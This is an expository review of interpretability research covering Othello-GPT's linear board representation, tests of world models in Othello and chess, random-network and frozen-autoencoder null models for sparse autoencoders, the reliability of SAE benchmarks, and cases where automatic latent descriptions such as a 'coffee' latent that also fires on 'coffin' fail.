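The team concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, that it uses this representation to choose moves, and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way". The last point mattered beyond Othello because much interpretability research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If a network could store the state of 64 tiles in some other form and still compute with it, linear probes and similar tools might be missing a great deal in language models too.

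### The neuron that changed sides

Neel Nanda had no part in this work, but Li had released the weights, data and code. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda says he was suspicious of the methods because they were so powerful. Gradient descent against a nonlinear probe can push a network far from its normal operation, and someone who really understood the representation should be able to edit it more simply. But the edits worked, which Nanda took as moderate evidence that the representation was nonlinear.

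Nanda later learned that, before anyone knew the answer, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had discussed the paper with Martin Wattenberg, one of its authors. Olah predicted that the probe was doing a computation on top of an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network had learned a truly nonlinear one.

Nanda began with individual neurons and activation patching, and noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 was especially informative. It responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when black was to move, and to the same tiles with the colours swapped when white was to move. These triggers are unrelated in terms of colour, but for the player to move, both mean "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". If the next tile on the diagonal past D1 is empty, this pattern makes a move there legal.

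This suggested that the network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. The description makes sense in hindsight, because the network predicts moves for both players and the rules are the same for each. By labeling discs "mine" and "yours", it can learn each rule once instead of separately for black and white. The main results took about 20 hours.

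### Why a linear probe for colour fails

A single occupied tile is enough to show how a linear representation can defeat a linear probe. Let c be the colour of its disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, and let p be the player to move, with the same signs. Suppose that the network stores the product m = p·c, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". There are four cases, and we can take them as equally common:

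| Disc colour c | Player to move p | Stored value m = p·c |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Black (+1) | Mine (+1) |
| Black (+1) | White (−1) | Yours (−1) |
| White (−1) | Black (+1) | Yours (−1) |
| White (−1) | White (−1) | Mine (+1) |

For each value of m (+1 or −1), the disc is black in one case and white in the other. Since c² is always 1, m·c = p·c² = p. The average of m·c is therefore the average of p, which is zero because it is each player's turn half the time. Both m and c also average zero, so they are uncorrelated.

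Giving the probe p as well doesn't help, because p is uncorrelated with c too. A linear probe computes w₁m + w₂p + b, and standard training on these four cases sets all three numbers to zero, which leaves it guessing. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two values, since c = p·m. It needs only two hidden units to do so:

c = max(0, m + p) + max(0, −m − p) − 1

If m and p are equal, one of the first two terms is 2 and the result is +1. If they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. Nanda suspected the nonlinear probe had learned something like this. The comparison with a random network could not have revealed this, because a random network doesn't contain m in any form a small probe can use.

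The example also explains the size of the original errors. Whether a tile is occupied is easy to work out from the moves, since a disc never leaves the board. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be wrong on half of the 47% of tiles that hold a disc, or about 23.5% of all tiles. Li and colleagues' linear probes had errors between 20.4% and 23.1%, depending on the layer, so they detected little more than which tiles were empty. A random network preserves much of that information too, which is why probes trained on it had similar errors.

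If the network stores m, a linear probe for colour trained only on black's turns, where m and c are equal, should work on those turns but give the wrong colour on white's turns. Nanda found both results, and the probes for the two players' turns pointed in nearly opposite directions.

### Which part of the claim fell

Nanda first published this as a blog post, with a handful of edits as case studies. The workshop paper that followed, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), includes more systematic tests. The team trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on the original network, and these reached 99.6% accuracy. With the old labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%. The linear probe with the new labels was more accurate than the nonlinear probe with the old ones at every layer.

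(The paper's figures for a random network are hard to interpret. They are between 34% and 37%, worse than always answering "empty", whereas Li and colleagues' linear probe got about 73% right on theirs. The two teams probably set up this baseline differently. It doesn't affect the comparison between labels, which uses the trained network.)

The team also replaced gradient descent with addition. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream:

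| Average errors per position | Changing a disc's owner | Removing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding a direction from the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Each illegal move among the top N takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 therefore means about one wrong move in every 20 positions. The difference between 0.10 and 0.12 is too small to matter, but the simpler edit is better evidence because a search through activation space might find an unusual activation that happens to produce the desired moves. Adding a fixed direction makes that much less likely, though the team did have to choose its strength and apply it at enough layers. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also recreated the linear probes and made near-perfect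 edits with their directions.

Wattenberg co-wrote both papers, so a member of the original team helped to correct its claim. The second paper overturned the first paper's conclusion that the representation was inherently nonlinear, by showing that the nonlinearity came only from the choice of labels. It also states that its results "do not contradict" the first paper. That is true of the measurements, since linear probes for black and white still fail, and of the claims that the network represents the board and uses it, which the new results strengthened.

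Nanda and colleagues themselves raise the objection that "linear" is then partly a matter of taste, using an example that Wattenberg contributed. Suppose a network computes gravity and one of its neurons holds the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second might be more natural, since Newton's law uses the square.

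The freedom to choose labels also makes the linear representation hypothesis hard to refute. Whenever a linear probe fails, a defender can reply that a better label exists. In Othello-GPT this reply had support, because Olah had made the prediction beforehand, the new label was simple, and edits based on it worked. The network's attention also fits the new description, since some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. Nanda called the result moderate evidence for the hypothesis, which seems about right for one small network on an artificial task. The result is stronger evidence that a linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong label.

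### How the network gets from board to moves

The linear probes soon complicated the claim they had strengthened. If Othello-GPT computes the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. To check this, Nanda and colleagues compared, for each position, the first layer at which the probes decoded all 64 tiles correctly with the first layer at which the residual stream yielded the correct set of moves.

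From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes worked out the legal moves before the board, and it did so more often towards the end. This was true even when the team required only 90% of the tiles to be right, or only the tiles that make the legal moves legal. Yet editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of choosing moves. Late in a game most of the remaining empty tiles are legal moves, so a simple rule that ignores much of the board could often be enough. This narrows the claim that the network uses its board, because the board explains only part of how it chooses moves.

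In 2024, researchers in a training programme that Nanda ran studied how the network computes the board. They found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, and concluded that the network had probably learned a "bag of heuristics" instead of one compact algorithm. One rule, for example, is roughly that if a player has just moved on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neighbouring discs in that row probably now belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers usually correct the error. The researchers also found hundreds of neurons that, much like neuron 1393, detect patterns that make a particular move legal. They could not rule out that a compact algorithm existed alongside the rules.

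This finding concerns the mechanism, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence that the network represents the board. A much neater mechanism may not have been available. A programmer would update the board after each move, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot feed its finished board for one move back into the calculation for the next, so it has to calculate the board at every point in the game in parallel. Even a tidy algorithm might look like a mass of local checks when spread across eight layers.

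### Whether this is a world model

Othello-GPT became well known because Li and colleagues presented it as evidence that a network trained only to predict the next token can build a "world model", an internal model of whatever produces its data. Part of the later dispute comes from people using that term in different ways.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three members of the original team, proposed a definition. A simple function, such as a linear one, must be able to turn the network's activations into a simplified description of the world. To exclude trivial cases, no equally simple function may produce the same description from the network's input or output. For the world model to count as causal, the network's output must also depend on it. The input condition matters for Othello because it rules out the distinction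 between empty and occupied tiles, which is already a linear function of the moves, so the case for a world model rests on which player owns each disc.

Othello-GPT meets this definition, at least approximately. The three authors accept that it also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics", but they hold that a world model can explain only part of a network's behaviour and still count as one. Their definition does not depend on behaviour, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table without modelling the game.

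Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the opposite approach and tested only behaviour. They argue that checking the next move is too easy, because two different boards can allow the same next move and differ only several moves later. Their compression test takes two different openings that lead to the same board and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction tests take two different boards and check whether the network separates the continuations that are legal on one but not on the other. They also made the network play on after replacing some of its moves with random legal ones, which they call detours. They ran all of this on the two networks that Li and colleagues had released:

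| Test (1 is perfect) | Synthetic games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction, recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The network behind the mine/yours finding passed, and the one trained on championship games failed. The compression test is stricter than a score of zero suggests, because a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations fails a pair of openings, and a move counts as accepted only if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A network that imitates experts may give legal but bad moves a lower probability than that. But the championship network also did very badly on the detour test, which has no such threshold.

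Vafa and colleagues suggest that the existing tests had missed this difference, but Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe had partly shown it, with an error of 9.4% on the championship network and 1.7% on the synthetic one. The result still narrows the claim considerably, because training on move lists produced a consistent model of the board only with millions of random games. The championship set was more than a hundred times smaller and also less varied, so we can't tell from these two networks which difference mattered.

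Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, claim considerably stronger support for a world model than either of the first two papers. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the same two sets of games. When trained on all the synthetic data, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. They then learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the two became. For seven pairs of models, the similarity was between 69% and 97%, which they took as a sign that the models had learned the same board.

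The first result shows that the finding about legal moves holds for more than one architecture. The similarity scores are weaker evidence than Yuan and Søgaard suggest, because they come from models trained on only 20,000 games. Models trained on that many synthetic games made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Bart and Mistral, the pair with the highest similarity, chose illegal moves about a third of the time, so they can't have shared an accurate representation of the board. They may have shared something simpler, such as a record of which tiles players had already used. When the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 3% and 6% on synthetic games and above 20% on championship games.

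The most demanding tests so far use chess. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on lists of chess moves and had each one play black against an adversary. The adversary picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. All 24 models made illegal moves against it. Even the model trained on 10 million random games by ordinary next-move prediction made an illegal move in 97% of games.

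Models trained on large sets of human games seemed to resist the adversary better. It succeeded in less than 40% of games against the ordinary next-move model trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess. When the games started from random positions 60 moves in, its success rate rose to 86%. The model's apparent strength had come partly from staying close to familiar games, much as Othello-GPT's championship version played legally until someone replaced its moves.

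Balogh and Jelasity did not test Othello-GPT, so their results don't overturn the findings about it, but they do weaken one reason for confidence in those findings. One version of Vafa and colleagues' detours replaces the network's move with the legal move to which it assigns the lowest probability. The synthetic Othello network handled these detours almost perfectly, but in chess the same attack was often about as weak as random play. A stronger adversary might find errors in Othello-GPT that the detours missed.

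Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes for the chess board and concluded that in most of their models the board had no causal role in choosing moves. Attacking the probe's reading of the board was not an effective way to cause illegal moves. In the models trained on large datasets, most of the illegal moves this attack caused were also illegal on the probe's board, so the model made the mistake even though the probe could read the correct information.

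This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Othello result, because the two experiments examined different layers. The chess probes read only the last layer, whose activation the network turns into a prediction in one step. Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's board from the middle layers onwards, and Nanda and colleagues found that they had to edit several layers to have much effect. A board that a network uses in its middle layers could still be readable in the last layer, after the network has stopped using it. To show that the chess models don't use their boards, someone would have to edit the board in the middle layers and find that the moves stay the same.

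## Adding a null model: interpretability scores on random networks

The random network in the Othello-GPT study was a null model. If the nonlinear probe had also read the board from that network, the probe's accuracy would have been no evidence that training had produced a representation of the board. Passing this test did not prove the description right. A tie with a null model also needs careful interpretation, because every null model leaves some things unchanged. Random weights remove whatever training put into a network but keep its architecture and input text.

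### The precedent of saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) was an early and influential use of this test in interpretability. It examined saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. Its premise was that an explanation of a network should change when the network's weights do, because the weights contain what the network has learned. For example, a gradient-based explanation of the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the pair (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation.

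They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, some methods, such as guided backpropagation, depended on neither the weights nor the training data. Such a method might do little more than outline the objects in a picture, and those outlines would look convincing for any network.

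*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes that conclusion, arguing that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The 2021 experiments therefore used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures, because its maps highlighted the object that mattered to the trained network and looked different for a random one. So a method can fail a randomization test because the inputs are too simple to separate good methods from bad ones. A similar problem arises with sparse autoencoders.

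### How a language model scores a latent

An SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers rely on auto-interpretability scores. In the procedure Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model reads texts on which a unit is active and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict how active the unit is on each token of new text, without access to the real activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

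Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so later versions use yes-or-no questions. In "detection", the judging model predicts whether a text activates the latent at all. In "fuzzing", the researchers mark certain tokens in each text, and the judge predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. For example, if the description is "the word 'papers'", the judge should accept the marking in "She filed the court «papers» on Monday" and reject the one in "She filed the court papers on «Monday»".

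Researchers often summarise the answers as an AUROC, which is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

None of these scores depends on whether the description is interesting. A latent that is active on only one word is the easiest kind to describe, and its activity is the easiest to predict.

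### The control in Anthropic's appendix

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the paper that did most to popularise SAEs for language models, already included a random network. The researchers trained SAEs at the AI company Anthropic on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. They focused on one SAE with 4,096 latents and argued that these were far easier to interpret than the MLP's 512 neurons. Without knowing which units were latents and which were neurons, one author rated a sample out of 14. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Anthropic's model Claude also predicted the activations of latents much better than those of neurons.

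The team recognised that such results might reflect the text more than the network, because patterns in how words occur could survive in the activations even if the network had done nothing useful with them. To check, they shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which keeps the distribution of weights but destroys their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the new latents were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". The others seemed to be active on arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could make little sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

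That conclusion rested on reading the latents, but the team reported in an appendix that the median automated score was higher for the random network. They traced this to single-token latents, which were more common in the random network and also purer, since they responded to the same token even when only weakly active. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, and those from the random network scored about as badly as ordinary neurons.

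Invented numbers show how an average can reverse the order:

| | Share of single-token latents | Their score | Score of the other latents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 40% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random network | 80% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The trained network's latents score at least as well in both groups, but the random network has the higher average because more of its latents are in the easy group.

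Another of the team's automated scores did distinguish the trained network from the random one. They gave Claude a description of a latent and a list of tokens, and asked which tokens would plausibly come next. Half were tokens that the latent makes more likely, and half were chosen at random. Claude was right about 74% of the time for the trained network's latents and about 50% of the time, or chance, for the random network's. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on how later weights use them, so agreement between a latent's description and its effect on the output must come from the network. This kind of score is easiest to compute in a one-layer model, where a latent affects the output almost directly.

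In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda, then outside Anthropic, reported that he had trained an SAE on another one-layer model and that the core results seemed to replicate. But replicating a result on a second trained network cannot show how a method scores on a random network, which has learned nothing.

### Random versions of Pythia

The appendix covered one very small model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Bristol, ran the comparison on larger ones, in a paper first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the weights from before training, and studied sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions:

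| Version | Weights | Vectors for the input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Before training | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Randomised, except embeddings | Random, matched to the trained weights in mean and variance | Trained |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Random, matched in the same way | Random, but the same each time a token occurs |
| Noise control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

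They drew 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to write the descriptions and judge the fuzzing examples. The curves for the trained and random networks were close together, while the noise control scored much lower. On other common measures of SAE quality, such as the share of activation variance the SAE reconstructs, the random networks were also closer to the trained one than to the control. The pattern held across layers and sizes, and when the team trained SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text.

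The control kept all the trained weights of the layers and still scored badly, while networks with random layers scored well as long as each token had the same vector every time it occurred. Fuzzing scores this high therefore seem to depend much more on consistent token vectors than on training.

A short calculation suggests why random layers do so little harm. Suppose each activation x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, so that x = Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

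Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The result is again a sum of a few directions, from the dictionary WD, and z has not changed. An SAE that could recover z before the random layer may be able to recover it afterwards. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs also preserved sparse structure, and perhaps added some. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

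The SAEs also had plenty of room for single-token latents. They had 64 latents for every coordinate of the residual stream, or about 262,000 for the largest model, whereas Pythia's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens.

Defenders of SAEs replied that random networks yield mostly single-token latents, as Anthropic's appendix had found, and that a tie on an easy test says little about the harder latents. The Bristol team's own data support this. To measure how concentrated a latent is, they calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that falls on each token t, across the texts on which it is most active, and took the entropy

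H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

A latent active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained network, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random networks. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the team also plotted each latent's entropy against its fuzzing score. In the random networks, latents spread over many tokens tended to score badly. The trained network had some latents that scored well despite being spread over many tokens, which are the kind researchers would most like to find.

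The printed examples are consistent with this. Each of the nine latents shown from random versions of that model responds to a single token in its top texts, such as "trainers", "tasks" or "Stark". By contrast, a trained latent from layer 8 responds to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development. The language model's descriptions could be wrong even for the simplest latents. It described the "Stark" latent, which was active in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A more accurate describer might therefore raise the scores of random networks further.

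Heap and colleagues narrowed their claim in response to this evidence. In an early version, they reported that random and trained transformers "produce similarly interpretable SAE latents" and suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The final title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, is about the scores. In the later text, they write that a high average score does not show that SAEs have captured what training adds, but they do not claim that SAEs fail to capture it. Even the new title is slightly stronger than their conclusion that the scores can be very similar "under certain conditions".

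The experiment showed that a high average auto-interpretability score does not prove that an SAE has found something the network learned. Single-token latents explain the tie, but a reader who sees only the average still cannot tell which kind of latent produced it. The problem also affects trained networks. Heap and colleagues tried a deliberately poor SAE with very few latents on Pythia-1B. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its auto-interpretability scores were about the same.

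### Freezing the autoencoder instead of the network

A random network shows whether a score depends on what the network learned, but not whether it depends on what the SAE learned. To test the SAE's contribution, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE.

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the dictionary of directions. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines:

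- In the frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine when each latent is active and only the directions learn.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with about 160 latents active at a time. They scored interpretability by having GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 latents from up to 15 texts, then judge whether the latent was active on each of 100 other texts. Half of those 100 texts activated the latent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

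The second test, sparse probing, measures whether a single latent can represent a concept such as positive sentiment. The researchers pick the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a linear probe on that latent alone. Chance performance is again 0.50.

The third is causal editing. The researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan and still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended attribute and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

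The headline results put the baselines at 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, at 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and at 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, no single baseline achieved all of these. For one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma, the detailed results were:

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
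| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder produced the good probing result, and the soft-frozen decoder produced the good editing result. The soft-frozen decoder also came close on interpretability, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so training could raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but a partial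 match may be enough for a good score.

Their follow-up experiment partly addresses this objection. When they required a similarity of 0.95, which limits the learned component to about 0.3, sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. Most of the score therefore does not depend on how far the directions can move.

The fully trained SAEs did have an advantage. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons on each measure, with three training runs per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that the SAEs are equal. The gap in probing was also wider at layer 19 of Gemma, where one type of trained SAE scored 0.81 and its best baseline scored 0.74.

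The causal-editing results from that layer and from Llama are hard to interpret. Nearly all the scores, including those of the trained SAEs, lie between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 on one part and 1 on the other, averaging 0.5, so similar scores in this range may only mean that none of the edits had much effect.

Unlike the latents from random Pythia models, some of the baselines' latents had abstract descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". This can happen because the underlying network was trained, and its activations carry such information. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with a given concept by chance, and sparse probing then selects the best of them. Choosing the mask in the editing test is also a search, and it may produce part of the effect, as optimised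 edits did when Wang and Veitch applied them to random attention heads.

### Testing recovery where the features are known

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so neither null model can show whether an SAE has found the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial activations from a set of known feature directions and checked how many of them each SAE recovered. Three of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong.

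The exception was TopK, a type that keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for every input and sets the rest to zero. The abstract's figure of 9% recovery for "SAEs" omits this exception. TopK also came first on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 100 active latents allowed for each type, its directions had an average best cosine similarity of 0.83 with the true ones, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for the other three types. On real activations, TopK's lead over its frozen baselines was no clearer than the other types' leads over theirs. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success depends on the artificial setting, but it could equally mean that the scores used on real activations cannot detect a better dictionary.

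They first posted the paper in February 2026 and revised it in November. In the revised abstract, they still conclude that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the closing discussion, they make a narrower claim, describing the findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence supports the narrower claim better. The frozen baselines show that researchers cannot infer from good scores that a dictionary is meaningful, but they do not show that the trained dictionaries are bad, because the scores do not distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones.

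### How reliable are the benchmarks?

The tests that Korznikov and colleagues used on real models follow SAEBench, the standard collection of measures for comparing SAEs. In May 2026, Chanin examined six of these measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin co-authored SAEBench, so this correction came from inside the original team.

One check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. When each SAE is scored only once, a difference between two SAEs has to be about 0.016 to be reliable for interpretability, and about 0.035 for single-latent probing. By that standard, the trained SAEs' lead of 0.03 over the frozen baselines is reliable for interpretability but not for probing. This is a rough guide because Korznikov and colleagues averaged several runs, and because retraining an SAE adds variation that rescoring it does not capture.

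Chanin also followed SAEs through training, on the assumption that a useful score should not fall as an SAE improves. Two measures failed this test. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents linked to gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether switching off the latents for one class, such as one profession, damages the probe for that class and spares the others. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

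SCR and TPP also did badly on artificial data with known features. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions, and SCR at its usual setting ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the usual setting had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends using neither. Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features, or combinations of features, that the SAEs were large enough to learn.

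This check could not include auto-interpretability, because artificial activations come with no text for a language model to describe. Auto-interpretability is among the most repeatable of the six measures, but that does not show it measures the right thing, and the results on random networks give reason to doubt that it does.

Small improvements on most of these scores are weak evidence that one SAE design is better than another. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that stood out from the noise of retraining, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, including single-latent sparse probing, a different variant won in each of the three training runs. A team that trained each variant once and published the best could easily have reported a difference that was due to luck.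 The most reliable measure was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

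## Testing on new inputs and tasks: critiques of sparse-autoencoder features

SAE benchmarks rate whole dictionaries, but SAEs became popular largely because of individual latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a middle layer of the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and presented latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, or in both text and images. When the team set a latent for "transit infrastructure" to five times its highest normal value and asked the model for the best way to the grocery store, its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

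In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) identify two main claims in this paper and in Bricken and colleagues' earlier one: that SAEs produce interpretable features, and that these features can steer a model. Many researchers also hoped that SAEs would find the units the model itself computes with. Paulo and Belrose (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that a 2022 Anthropic paper referred to a way to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". Bricken and colleagues more modestly called latents a more monosemantic unit of analysis than neurons, meaning that each latent is closer to having a single meaning.

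They also wrote that "we don't believe our features are completely monosemantic" and suspected that weak activations had other meanings. Templeton and colleagues thought that even their largest SAE, with about 34 million latents, was orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Durmus and colleagues, also at Anthropic, treated automatic descriptions of latents as hypotheses, and warned that a latent labelled as relating to discrimination might not raise or lower discrimination in predictable ways. Outside researchers therefore mostly tested how far the published examples generalise, which the original teams had left partly open.

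### Descriptions that fail on other texts

A description of a neuron or latent may fit one set of texts and fail on another. Before SAEs, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset they used to find it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that such neurons may respond to several unrelated things, in which case each dataset would reveal whichever is common in it.

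In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions written by language models, the kind that OpenAI had introduced along with auto-interpretability scores. According to Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, the descriptions had errors of both precision and recall. For example, if a neuron described as "names of fruit" does not activate on "mango", the description covers too much, which is an error of precision. If it also activates on "orchard", the description covers too little, which is an error of recall.

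SAEs were supposed to reduce such errors by giving each meaning its own latent. But Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024 that a latent can have gaps that are hard to guess from its description, a problem they called feature absorption. In Paulo and Belrose's example, an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent should also activate on "lion", but it may not.

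The training objective can reward this. Let g be the direction for "starts with L" and s the direction for "lion", both of length 1 and at right angles, and suppose that the network's activation at "lion" is g + s. The SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- It can use both latents with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2.
- It can tilt the "lion" direction to (g + s)/√2 and use that latent alone, with a value of √2, or about 1.41.

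Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has fewer active latents and a smaller penalty. In the second, the "lion" latent has absorbed part of the general one. The description "starts with L" still fits the general latent on almost every other word, so a test on randomly chosen texts will probably miss the exception. Someone who uses the general latent to detect words starting with L will miss "lion".

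### The coffee latent and the coffin latent

Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so they replicated Anthropic's main results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. A layer 18 latent described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved much like Anthropic's examples. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the latent amplified, it continued with coffee. Latents for sadness, lists and hypothetical statements also matched their descriptions, both in the texts that activated them and in their effects on the output.

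Other latents did not match their descriptions. One in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When the team suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Both tests suggest that this latent represents the letters "coff" and has little to do with the drink. Another latent, supposedly about Morocco, was active on "morsel" and "morals". The automatic descriptions were wrong, but both latents are consistent enough to be reinterpreted. Even better descriptions would disappoint anyone who hoped that latents would correspond to human concepts.

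Descriptions also failed to separate similar latents. Layer 18 had five latents about coffee, with descriptions such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each one, the researchers wrote a list of ten terms that should activate it strongly. The intended latent was the most active of the five on only two lists, compared with one expected by chance.

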